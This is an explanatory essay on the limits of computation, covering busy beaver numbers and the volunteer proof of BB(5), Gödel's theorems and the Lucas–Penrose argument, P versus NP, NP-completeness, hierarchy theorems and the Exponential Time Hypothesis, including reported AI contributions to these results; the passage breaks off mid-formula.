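| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | Stop |

The longest-running two-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts stops after six steps and leaves four 1s in a row, so BB(2) = 6. The other known values are BB(1) = 1, BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870.

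No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. As *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) notes, a four-state machine that runs for 108 steps will never stop, since BB(4) is 107. A computable upper limit on BB(n) would also make the halting problem solvable, so none exists.

BB eventually overtakes every computable function f, including the Ackermann function. For any n, we can build a machine that writes n on its tape in binary, computes f(n), and then counts up to f(n) before it stops, which takes more than f(n) steps. Writing n takes a number of states roughly proportional to the number of binary digits in n. The rest of the machine needs a fixed number of states, say 1,000, however large n is. When n is 2,000, it has only 11 binary digits, so the whole machine has far fewer than n states. The same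 is true for every larger n, so BB(n) is greater than f(n) from that point on.

The same growth appears in puzzles that don't mention computers. Wang tiles are squares with coloured edges, and neighbouring edges must match. If a set of tiles cannot cover an infinite plane, it also fails to cover some large enough square. So for each number of tiles there is a cutoff, a size of square large enough to reveal every such failure. The physics paper *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) uses a translation of Turing machines into Wang tiles to show that a cutoff of this kind grows at least as fast as the busy beaver function. So no algorithm can compute the cutoff for every number of tiles, even though it is always finite.

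### How volunteers proved BB(5)

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the maximum, someone had to show that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the maximum for four-state machines, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever do it. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to find a proof. Most of its contributors had no academic post, and some remain anonymous. They finished the proof in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

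There are about 16.7 trillion five-state rule tables. The proof avoids most of them by starting with an empty table and adding a rule only when the machine needs one. It also skips tables that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Each machine then goes through a series of programs called deciders. No decider can work for all machines, but each can settle some of them. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes none where the machine stops, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. A simple case is a machine that moves right and stays in state A whenever it reads a 0, since it will only ever read more 0s. No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed their own proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

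A proof this long would be very hard to check by hand, so the project used Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. An anonymous contributor called mxdys released the complete Coq proof in 2024. It includes the deciders, the program that lists the machines, and proofs that these programs are correct. Coq runs the programs as part of the check, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that contains the definitions and the main claim.

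### BB(6) and the machines nobody can settle

The best lower bound for BB(6) comes from a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the machine stops after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps, where 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Even the much smaller bound from 2022 has more digits than the cosmos has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Nobody can run such a machine to the end, so researchers prove rules that each summarise a huge number of steps, then apply those rules.

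Nobody has proved an upper bound. On 30 October 2026 the project's list still had 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. The 8 September list had 964, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's newsletter for that month, attributes much of the progress to AI solvers.

Some of the remaining machines may be extremely hard to settle. One, called Antihydra, amounts to a puzzle about a sequence that starts at 8. If a number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, this will almost certainly never happen. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of it happening is less than 1 in 10 to the power 224 million. But this estimate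 is not a proof, and the puzzle resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for decades.

AI systems have recently found more of these puzzles. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports exact arithmetic rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. The researchers found the rules with a system based on Google's Gemini models and checked them in Lean, another proof assistant. Whether the eleven machines stop is still unknown, and the paper calls its classification of them provisional until the busy beaver community accepts it.

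Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but they are partly joking, because earlier predictions like it were wrong.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 limit what formal systems can prove. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The theorems apply to any system that is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. The first theorem states that some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved in such a system. The second states that the system cannot prove its own consistency. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) explains that Gödel's original proof of the first theorem needed an assumption slightly stronger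 than consistency, and that J. Barkley Rosser later showed consistency is enough.

The first theorem also follows from the unsolvability of the halting problem, if we assume that the system proves only true statements. Suppose the system could prove, for every program, either that the program stops or that it never stops. Then we could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until we found one that showed whether our program stops. Since this is impossible, there is some program M for which the system can prove neither. M must run forever, because if it stopped, a record of its steps would prove that it stops. So "M never stops" is a true statement that the system cannot prove.

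Nearly all of modern mathematics can be derived from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. A program can go through every possible proof in ZF and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If the program fits on a Turing machine with n states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) either. With that value, a proof could follow the machine for BB(n) steps, show that it was still running, and conclude that it never stops.

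Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that standard set theory cannot prove runs forever. Others have since found much smaller ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was 432 states in August 2025, and four people reduced it to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. Two of them used ChatGPT to find their machines. The last three records have formal proofs written with AI help, though the sources are GitHub files, not published papers.

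If the latest result is right and ZF proves only true statements about programs, ZF cannot determine BB(215) or any later value. The proof of BB(5) uses only methods available in ZF, so the first value ZF cannot determine would then lie between BB(6) and BB(215), inclusive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that this value is no later than BB(20). After the new bound for BB(6) in 2025, he wrote in a comment on his blog post *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his estimate of where unprovability begins. Stronger axioms can settle more values, but the same theorems apply to the new system.

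### Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

Some philosophers have argued that Gödel's theorems limit machines but not people. The British philosopher John Lucas made the argument in 1961. Suppose that a machine F produces exactly the statements about numbers that human mathematicians could ever prove. If F is consistent, Gödel's method gives a true statement G(F) that F never produces. But a human who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true, so F does not match human ability. Since F could be any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

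This version has a gap. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the human has to know that F is consistent.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to close the gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), with an argument that Cheng considers the most sophisticated of its kind:

1. A mathematician supposes that her methods of finding mathematical truths are equivalent to some machine F.
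2. She trusts her methods to lead only to truths. So, on this supposition, F produces only truths, and so does F′, which is F with "my methods are equivalent to F" as an extra assumption.
3. F′ is therefore consistent, and its Gödel statement G(F′) is true.
4. She has just reached G(F′) using only her own methods and that extra assumption, which is exactly what F′ can do. But Gödel's theorem says that F′ cannot prove G(F′).
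5. So her methods are not equivalent to F.

She only has to trust her own reasoning, as mathematicians do every day, without examining F from the outside or proving that it is consistent. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by a method that they could know to be sound. He also thought that any procedure they use ought to be one they could know about, which would rule out a hidden algorithm.

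The second step is the weakest. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, so if the mathematician is such a machine, she cannot prove that her methods are consistent. The contradiction therefore shows only that either she is not a machine or she cannot establish her own soundness, and it gives no reason to prefer the first conclusion.

Cheng describes a related result by the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose Lucas had a mechanical rule that, for every consistent machine, gives a statement the machine does not produce. Then the statements the rule gives must contradict one another. If they did not, some consistent machine would produce exactly those statements, and the rule would have to give a statement that this machine does not produce. That is impossible, because the machine produces everything the rule gives. To avoid this,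 Lucas would have to apply his rule only to consistent machines, and no algorithm can pick those out. He could claim that humans can pick them out without an algorithm, but that is what he was trying to prove.

Another reply is that humans make mistakes. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction. Gödel's theorems do not prevent an inconsistent machine from producing G(F), along with some false statements. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested giving up consistency as the obvious way round the theorems. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) similarly argues that mathematicians choose their assumptions fallibly and without fixed rules, and that nothing in Gödel's work shows that a machine couldn't do the same.

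Penrose's defenders can answer that mathematicians usually find and correct their errors, so the argument should concern what an ideal mathematician would accept after enough checking. The reply is fair, but it makes step 2 harder to justify, because people know even less about whether an ideal mathematician's beliefs are consistent than about whether their own are.

Gödel believed that minds exceed machines but did not think his theorems proved it. He claimed only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about numbers that no human mind could ever solve. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Lucas and Penrose went beyond Gödel by asserting the first option outright. Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find their arguments fully convincing, though they disagree about where the arguments fail.

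The limits in this section apply to people as much as to machines, unless some version of the Lucas–Penrose argument succeeds. No human has a reliable method for deciding whether an arbitrary program stops, and neither the mathematicians working on Antihydra nor their software have determined whether it does. Penrose suggested that the brain uses quantum effects that no Turing machine can simulate. If it does, engineers might one day build a device that uses them too, so people might not keep their advantage.

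## What makes a solvable problem too costly to solve?

Complexity theorists classify solvable problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For some of these problems, including chess generalized to boards of any size, they have proved that no algorithm runs in polynomial time.

### Why polynomial time?

In 1965 Alan Cobham and the mathematician Jack Edmonds separately proposed polynomial time as the test of whether an algorithm is practical. Edmonds was working on how to split a group into compatible pairs, such as roommates. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to split 40 people into pairs, too many to try. His algorithm starts with a few pairs and keeps rearranging them to fit more people in. For n people, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to n⁴, which is about 2.6 million when n is 40.

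One advantage of this test is that it hardly depends on the machine, since ordinary kinds of computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown. Programmers can also run one polynomial-time algorithm on the output of another, and the total time is still polynomial, because a power of a power of n is itself a power of n.

Polynomial running time can be a badly misleading test of whether an algorithm is practical in extreme cases. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but at a billion steps a second it would need 40 trillion years for an input of size 2. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential, but at the same speed it would finish an input of size 300,000 in about three hours. The exponential algorithm eventually becomes slower, but only when n passes about 16.6 million, where each algorithm would need about 10⁷²² steps.

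When a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, further work has nearly always produced a reasonable one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*. "Reasonable" here means at most c × nᵏ steps, with c below 1,000 and k below 7. That limit is still generous, since with c = 1,000 and k = 6, an input of size 1,000 would take more than 30,000 years. Running times between polynomial and exponential, such as 2 to the power √n, are borderline cases, according to the same notes.

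### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. To see what might lie outside it, consider 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition names three variables or their negations, and at least one of the three must hold. Here is a small instance:

1. a, or b, or c
2. not a, or not b, or c
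3. not a, or b, or not c

The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Setting a and b to true and c to false breaks condition 2. Setting all three to true works, because a satisfies condition 1, c satisfies condition 2 and b satisfies condition 3. Checking this takes at most nine lookups.

Searching for a solution is also easy here because three variables have only eight possible assignments, but n variables have 2ⁿ. With 100 variables and 1,000 conditions, checking one assignment takes at most 3,000 lookups, while trying every assignment would again take 40 trillion years. Better methods exist, and programs often solve much larger instances, but nobody has found an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time.

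NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers can be checked in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V such that the answer for an instance x is yes exactly when V accepts x together with some string w. This string, called a certificate, must have length at most polynomial in the length of x. For 3-SAT, the certificate is an assignment that satisfies all the conditions. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", from an equivalent definition that uses machines able to guess.

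Every problem in P is also in NP, since the verifier V can solve the problem without using the certificate. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, a question called P versus NP.

The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers, and "no" answers can be much harder to confirm. In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. The trip is a certificate that a route of at most that length exists, and anyone with the map can check it by adding up the distances. But it took until May 2004 to show that no shorter trip exists. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026).

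### Turning 3-SAT into a network problem

An instance of the clique problem is a network of points, with lines joining some of them, and a number k. The problem is to decide whether the network contains k points that are all joined to one another. If the points are people and the lines are friendships, a clique is a group in which everyone is friends with everyone else. The problem seems to have nothing to do with true and false.

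We can translate any instance of 3-SAT into an instance of the clique problem:

1. For each condition, draw three points and label them with the condition's three options.
2. Draw a line between two points if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other. So "a" gets no line to "not a".
3. Set k equal to the number of conditions.

The instance above gives nine points. Of the 27 pairs of points from different conditions, six are contradictory, which leaves 21 lines. One clique of size three consists of "a" from condition 1, "c" from condition 2 and "b" from condition 3, which gives the assignment we found earlier. Another consists of "b" from condition 1 and "not a" from each of the other two. This gives a second solution, in which a is false, b is true and c can be either.

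The translation works for any list of conditions. If an assignment satisfies them all, we can pick one true option from each condition. No two of these options contradict each other, so their points form a clique of size k. Conversely, a clique of size k must contain exactly one point from each condition, because points from the same condition have no lines between them. The labels on these points never contradict each other, so we can make them all true and give any remaining variables any values.

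The translation is also fast. A thousand conditions give 3,000 points, so a computer has to consider about 4.5 million pairs. A polynomial-time algorithm for the clique problem would therefore give one for 3-SAT. This reduction shows that the clique problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, up to a polynomial. Showing that 3-SAT is at least as hard as the clique problem would need a translation in the other direction.

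### The Cook–Levin theorem

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP has a polynomial-time reduction to it. The existence of such a problem is not obvious, because NP includes scheduling, route planning, circuit design and countless problems that nobody has thought of. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in North America and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently proved that NP-complete problems exist. Cook's example was satisfiability.

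The only thing every problem in NP is guaranteed to have is a checking algorithm, so the proof translates that algorithm into conditions. Suppose V is a Turing machine that takes at most p steps on a given instance, where p is polynomial in the size of the instance. In p steps the head can move at most p squares, so a complete record of the run fits in a grid with one row for each step and one column for each square. We create a true-or-false variable for every possible fact about this grid, such as "at step 5, square 3 contains a 1" or "at step 5, the head is on square 3 in the carry state".

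The conditions then make the grid a correct record. Some of them fix the first row so that it contains the instance, but leave the squares for the certificate open. Others require the machine to finish by accepting. The rest make each row follow from the one before it. For example, the machine that adds 1 to a binary number has a rule that in the carry state it changes a 1 to a 0. For step 5 and square 3, this becomes:

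- at step 5 the head is *not* on square 3 in the carry state, or
- at step 5 square 3 does *not* contain a 1, or
- at step 6 square 3 contains a 0.

This is already a 3-SAT condition. Longer conditions need an extra variable. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or e" together with "not e or c or d".

An assignment that satisfies all these conditions contains a certificate and a record of V accepting it. So the conditions can all be satisfied exactly when the answer to the original instance is yes. The number of variables grows roughly as p², which is still polynomial.

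If someone found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, we could solve any problem in NP by translating its instances into 3-SAT and running that algorithm. Suppose the translation turns an instance of size n into one of size n², and the 3-SAT algorithm takes N³ steps on inputs of size N. Running the algorithm on the translated instance then takes n⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for the clique problem would also let us solve every problem in NP, because they all reduce to the clique problem by way of 3-SAT. The clique problem is itself in NP, because the list of k points is a certificate.

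The growth in size matters more for algorithms that are faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. If 3-SAT took 2 to the power √N steps and translating a problem into 3-SAT increased its size from n to N = n², the total would be 2ⁿ steps, which may be no improvement. This is why, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, a recent 3-SAT algorithm from OpenAI does not help with the shortest round trip. Experts are still examining the algorithm. If it is correct, it would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time 2 to the power cn for some constant c above zero.

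Researchers have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete. *Computational Complexity*, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives examples from Gasarch's new textbook. They include deciding whether the player about to move in the board game Settlers of Catan can win on that turn, and whether a player can reach a given level in Super Mario Brothers. The blog notes that some versions of the Mario problem are harder.

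### Polynomial memory and exponential time

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is a two-player version of 3-SAT. The players take turns choosing values for the variables, and the first player wins if every condition holds at the end. The problem is to decide whether the first player can win no matter how the second player plays.

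In our small instance she can. She makes a false, which satisfies conditions 2 and 3, and after her opponent chooses b she makes c true, which satisfies condition 1. But a single assignment no longer proves that the answer is yes, because she needs a reply to everything her opponent might do. With 100 variables, the opponent makes 50 choices, which gives about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. An algorithm can explore these one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it needs little memory but a lot of time.

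Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that Go on an n-by-n board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. EXPTIME contains PSPACE and consists of the yes-or-no problems solvable in time 2^(n^k) for some constant k.

| Class | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | time to solve, polynomial | Do two numbers have a common divisor above 1? |
| NP | time to check a yes answer, polynomial | Can all the conditions in a 3-SAT instance hold? |
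| PSPACE | memory, polynomial | Can the first player win the 3-SAT game? |
| EXPTIME | time to solve, exponential | Can White force a win from this position in n-by-n chess? |

Each class includes the one above it in the table. P is inside NP for the reason given earlier. NP is inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every certificate in turn, erasing each one before writing the next. PSPACE is inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so it must either stop within that many steps or repeat a configuration and run forever.

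### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which states that algorithms can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. Larger time classes therefore do contain new problems. For example, some problems have an algorithm that takes about n³ steps but none that takes about n². The proof doesn't rely on any conjecture, and it uses the same method as the halting problem proof, with a time limit added.

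To compare polynomial with exponential time, we can write a program D that works as follows:

1. Its input is the text of a program P, which has length n.
2. D runs P on P's own text for at most 2ⁿ steps.
3. If P outputs "yes" in that time, D outputs "no". If P outputs "no", D outputs "yes". If P has not finished, D outputs "no".

D always stops because of the time limit. Simulating each step of P needs some extra work, so D takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps, but its running time is still exponential. So D solves a problem in EXPTIME.

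Now suppose a program Q solves the same problem in polynomial time, say n¹⁰⁰ steps. We can make Q's text at least 1,000 symbols long by adding comments that do nothing. When n is 1,000, n¹⁰⁰ is 10³⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹, so Q finishes within the time limit when D runs it on its own text. D then outputs the opposite of what Q outputs, so Q does not solve the same problem. The argument works for any fixed power if we make the text long enough.

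Unlike the program that the halting problem proof rules out, D exists, and the contradiction here shows that no polynomial-time program can match it. P is therefore strictly smaller than EXPTIME. Since NP and PSPACE lie between them, at least one of the three steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must be strict. Most experts believe that all three are, but nobody has proved it for any particular one.

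### Chess on an n-by-n board

D's problem is artificial, and few people would want to solve it. To prove that a more natural problem needs more than polynomial time, it is enough to show that every problem in EXPTIME reduces to it in polynomial time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein did this for a version of chess with an n-by-n board and one king per side. The number of pieces can grow with the board, and no rule declares a draw after many moves without progress. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position.

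This problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is in EXPTIME and is at least as hard as every other problem in that class. It has no polynomial-time algorithm, because if it did, every problem in EXPTIME would have one too, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem.

The theorem implies nothing about ordinary 8-by-8 chess, which has only finitely many positions. A program could immediately look up the result for any of them in a complete table, though the table would be far too large to build. Checkers on an n-by-n board is also EXPTIME-complete, but in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved by computer that the ordinary game is a draw if both players play perfectly.

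N-by-n chess is in EXPTIME because an algorithm can solve it by working backwards from the end of the game. Each square is empty or has one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power n² arrangements. The algorithm lists them all and marks those where White has delivered checkmate. It then repeatedly marks each position where White is to move and has a move to a marked position, and each position where Black is to move and has at least one legal move but every such move leads to a marked position. When it can mark nothing more, the marked positions are exactly those where White can force a win.

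The result also depends on the rules. If the game must end within a number of moves polynomial in n, an algorithm can explore one line of play at a time, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

Simple games such as nim can have even more possible moves than chess and still be easy to play perfectly, so Fraenkel rejects the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning method is to write the pile sizes in binary, one below another, and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 5 and 7 (011, 101 and 111), the last column has three 1s, so a winning move is to take one counter from the pile of 7.

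The mailing-list post *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?* accepts that people can find useful principles for chess, but takes the theorem as initial evidence that many of its tactics will always resist simple analysis. The theorem is weak evidence about ordinary chess, because its proof builds special positions on very large boards and doesn't show that similar positions fit on 64 squares. Better evidence is that in centuries of play, nobody has found a simple rule for chess like the one for nim.

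### How much memory does a long computation need?

A Turing machine that runs for t steps can use at most about t squares of tape, because each head moves at most one square per step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed how to do the same computation with less tape, but only reduced it to about t/log t squares. For decades many experts believed that no general method could do much better, and some proved results about randomness that relied on this assumption.

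In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any multitape Turing machine that runs for t steps can be simulated in memory proportional to √(t log t). Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would need about 6 million tape squares, compared with 25 billion using the 1975 method.

His proof divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each head can move at most b squares during a block, so a block's result depends only on the results of a few earlier blocks, and each result takes about b squares to write down. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, so working backwards from the last block gives a tree with about t/b levels. The value at the top gives the outcome of the whole computation.

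The obvious way to evaluate this tree stores a result of size b at each level, which takes (t/b) × b = t squares and saves nothing. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that shares one area of memory among all the levels. It adds new values to whatever the memory already contains and later subtracts them again, so each level needs only about log b squares of its own. The total is then proportional to

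b + (t/b) × log b.

A larger b increases the first term and reduces the second. They are about equal when b is √(t log t), which gives Williams's bound. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) reduces the free memory to about √t, if the machine can also borrow memory that is full of other data and restore it afterwards.

Cook and Mertz's method saves memory but takes a number of steps exponential in b, so it is far too slow for running real software on a smaller computer. Williams does not know how to extend his result to all random-access machines, which, like ordinary computers, can jump to any memory location in one step.

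The result does give a new limit that relies on no conjecture. The space hierarchy theorem, the counterpart of the one for time, states that machines with more memory can solve more problems. Suppose every problem solvable with n squares of memory could be solved in n¹·⁹ steps. Williams's method would then solve them all with about n⁰·⁹⁵ squares, times a small logarithmic factor. The space hierarchy theorem rules this out. The same argument works for any exponent below 2, so some problems that need only n squares of memory take almost n² steps on a multitape machine.

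To prove that PSPACE is larger than P, someone would have to replace n² here with every fixed power of n. Williams calls his result only a little progress towards that. He also thinks it was lucky that Cook and Mertz found their method first. He writes that if he had already shown that saving enough memory on trees would overturn the 1975 bound, researchers, including himself, would probably have taken this as a sign that such a saving was impossible, and might have stopped looking.

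## How much of this hardness has been proved?

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT, the clique problem or finding the shortest round trip needs more than polynomial time. The proof that n-by-n chess is hard relies on no conjecture, but claims that NP-complete problems are hard depend at least on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Many researchers also relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), until OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it is false. In November the two companies announced proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

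### P versus NP

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution to P versus NP. The institute still listed the problem as unsolved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review.

Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. In a poll that Bill Gasarch published in 2019, 88% of respondents did. One reason is that people in many fields have long looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, often with money at stake, and nobody has found one.

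Another reason is that known fast algorithms solve problems very close to NP-complete ones, but not the NP-complete problems themselves. If every condition involves only two variables, the problem is called 2-SAT and is in P. Given "a or b", making a false forces b to be true, which may force another variable, and so on. The instance has no solution exactly when some variable would be forced to be false if it were true and true if it were false, which a computer can check quickly. With three variables in a condition, making one option false still leaves a choice between two, so the method no longer works. If P and NP were equal, it would be odd that no one has ever found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem by accident.

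If P = NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP problems, finding an answer would be about as easy as checking one. For example, the problem "does this statement have a formal proof of at most N symbols?" is in NP, because a computer can check a proof quickly. Mathematicians could then ask a computer for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture no longer than a million pages, and either get one or learn that none exists. Most of today's encryption would also fail.

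Even if P = NP, there might be no practical effect. In 1973 Levin described an algorithm that, if P = NP, solves every instance of 3-SAT that has a solution in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks whether each output is a valid certificate. Levin's algorithm is slower than a given fast program by a factor of about 2ᴸ, where L is that program's length in binary digits. For a program of 1,000 digits, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

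If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time on some instances. Proving P ≠ NP would not show which instances are hard, how common they are, or that any encryption is secure.

### Three barriers to a proof

Diagonalisation, the method behind the halting problem and the time hierarchy theorem, cannot settle P versus NP by itself. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered machines with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any instance of some fixed problem in one step. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem still works if every machine has the same oracle, because the simulating program can pass the simulated machine's queries to it. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first can be any PSPACE-complete problem, since machines with that oracle can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in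 polynomial time, with or without certificates. The second oracle contains a carefully chosen list of strings, and the problem is whether the list includes any string of length n. Such a string is a certificate, but without it an algorithm may have to check nearly all 2ⁿ possibilities. So a proof that works with every oracle, as simple diagonalisation does, cannot show that P and NP are equal or that they are different. This barrier is called relativisation.

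In the 1980s many researchers turned to Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) notes that a circuit of about T log T gates can do the work of a multitape Turing machine that runs for T steps. A proof that some NP problem needs very large circuits would therefore show that P ≠ NP. The usual plan was to find a property that no function with small circuits has, and then show that the hard function has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle to this plan. They called a proof natural if most random functions have the property it uses and a computer can test for that property quickly from a full table of the function's outputs. Nearly all the known proofs are natural. Such a test could distinguish the outputs of small circuits from random ones, but cryptographers believe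 that some small circuits produce outputs no fast test can distinguish from random. If they are right, no natural proof can work against general circuits.

Around 1990 researchers got past the relativisation barrier on some other questions by turning logical conditions into polynomials. For example, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which is 1 if either variable is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The polynomial also has a value when a is 5, and these extra values help catch errors in a claimed computation. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method is not enough for P versus NP, a barrier they called algebrisation. They considered machines that can consult both an oracle and a polynomial that agrees with it on all inputs of 0s and 1s. The earlier polynomial proofs still work in this setting, but some oracles of this kind make P and NP equal and others make them different.

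These barriers rule out certain methods, but a proof that combines methods can avoid them. In 2010, Ryan Williams proved a lower bound this way for a restricted kind of circuit, relying on an algorithm slightly faster than trying every input.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c above zero, 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps in the worst case. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is more specific than P ≠ NP.

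Researchers had already improved on brute force by then, and they kept doing so. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer, and *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists two later ones. The last column gives the running time for 100 variables at a billion steps a second, ignoring polynomial factors.

| Method | Steps | c | 100 variables |
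|---|---|---|---|
| Try every assignment | 2ⁿ | 1 | 40 trillion years |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618ⁿ | 0.69 | 25,000 years |
| Makino and others | 1.3303ⁿ | 0.41 | 41 minutes |
| Hertli, using random choices | 1.308ⁿ | 0.39 | 8 minutes |

The improvement from the first row to the last is very large, but each method still has a fixed c. ETH implies that c cannot get arbitrarily close to zero.

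A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), concerns k-SAT, in which each condition involves k variables. SETH is the conjecture that no fixed c below 1 is enough for every k. It implies ETH, so if ETH is false, SETH is false too.

The hypotheses were useful because reductions from 3-SAT turn them into lower bounds for other problems. The obvious way to find a clique of size k among n points takes about nᵏ steps, and researchers used such reductions to show that ETH rules out any large improvement in the exponent. SETH even gives lower bounds for problems in P. One such problem is to find, among n rows of 0s and 1s, two rows that never have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and if SETH is true, no algorithm can solve the problem in n¹·⁹⁹ steps once the rows are long enough.

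Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* ("Artificial intelligence has overturned a famous hypothesis. Mathematicians are clutching their heads"). Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the refutation could affect about 50 of his own papers, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

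On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic published its own a few hours later. Both companies date their models' discovery to 16 October. OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm for k-SAT, for any fixed k, that takes

2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n)

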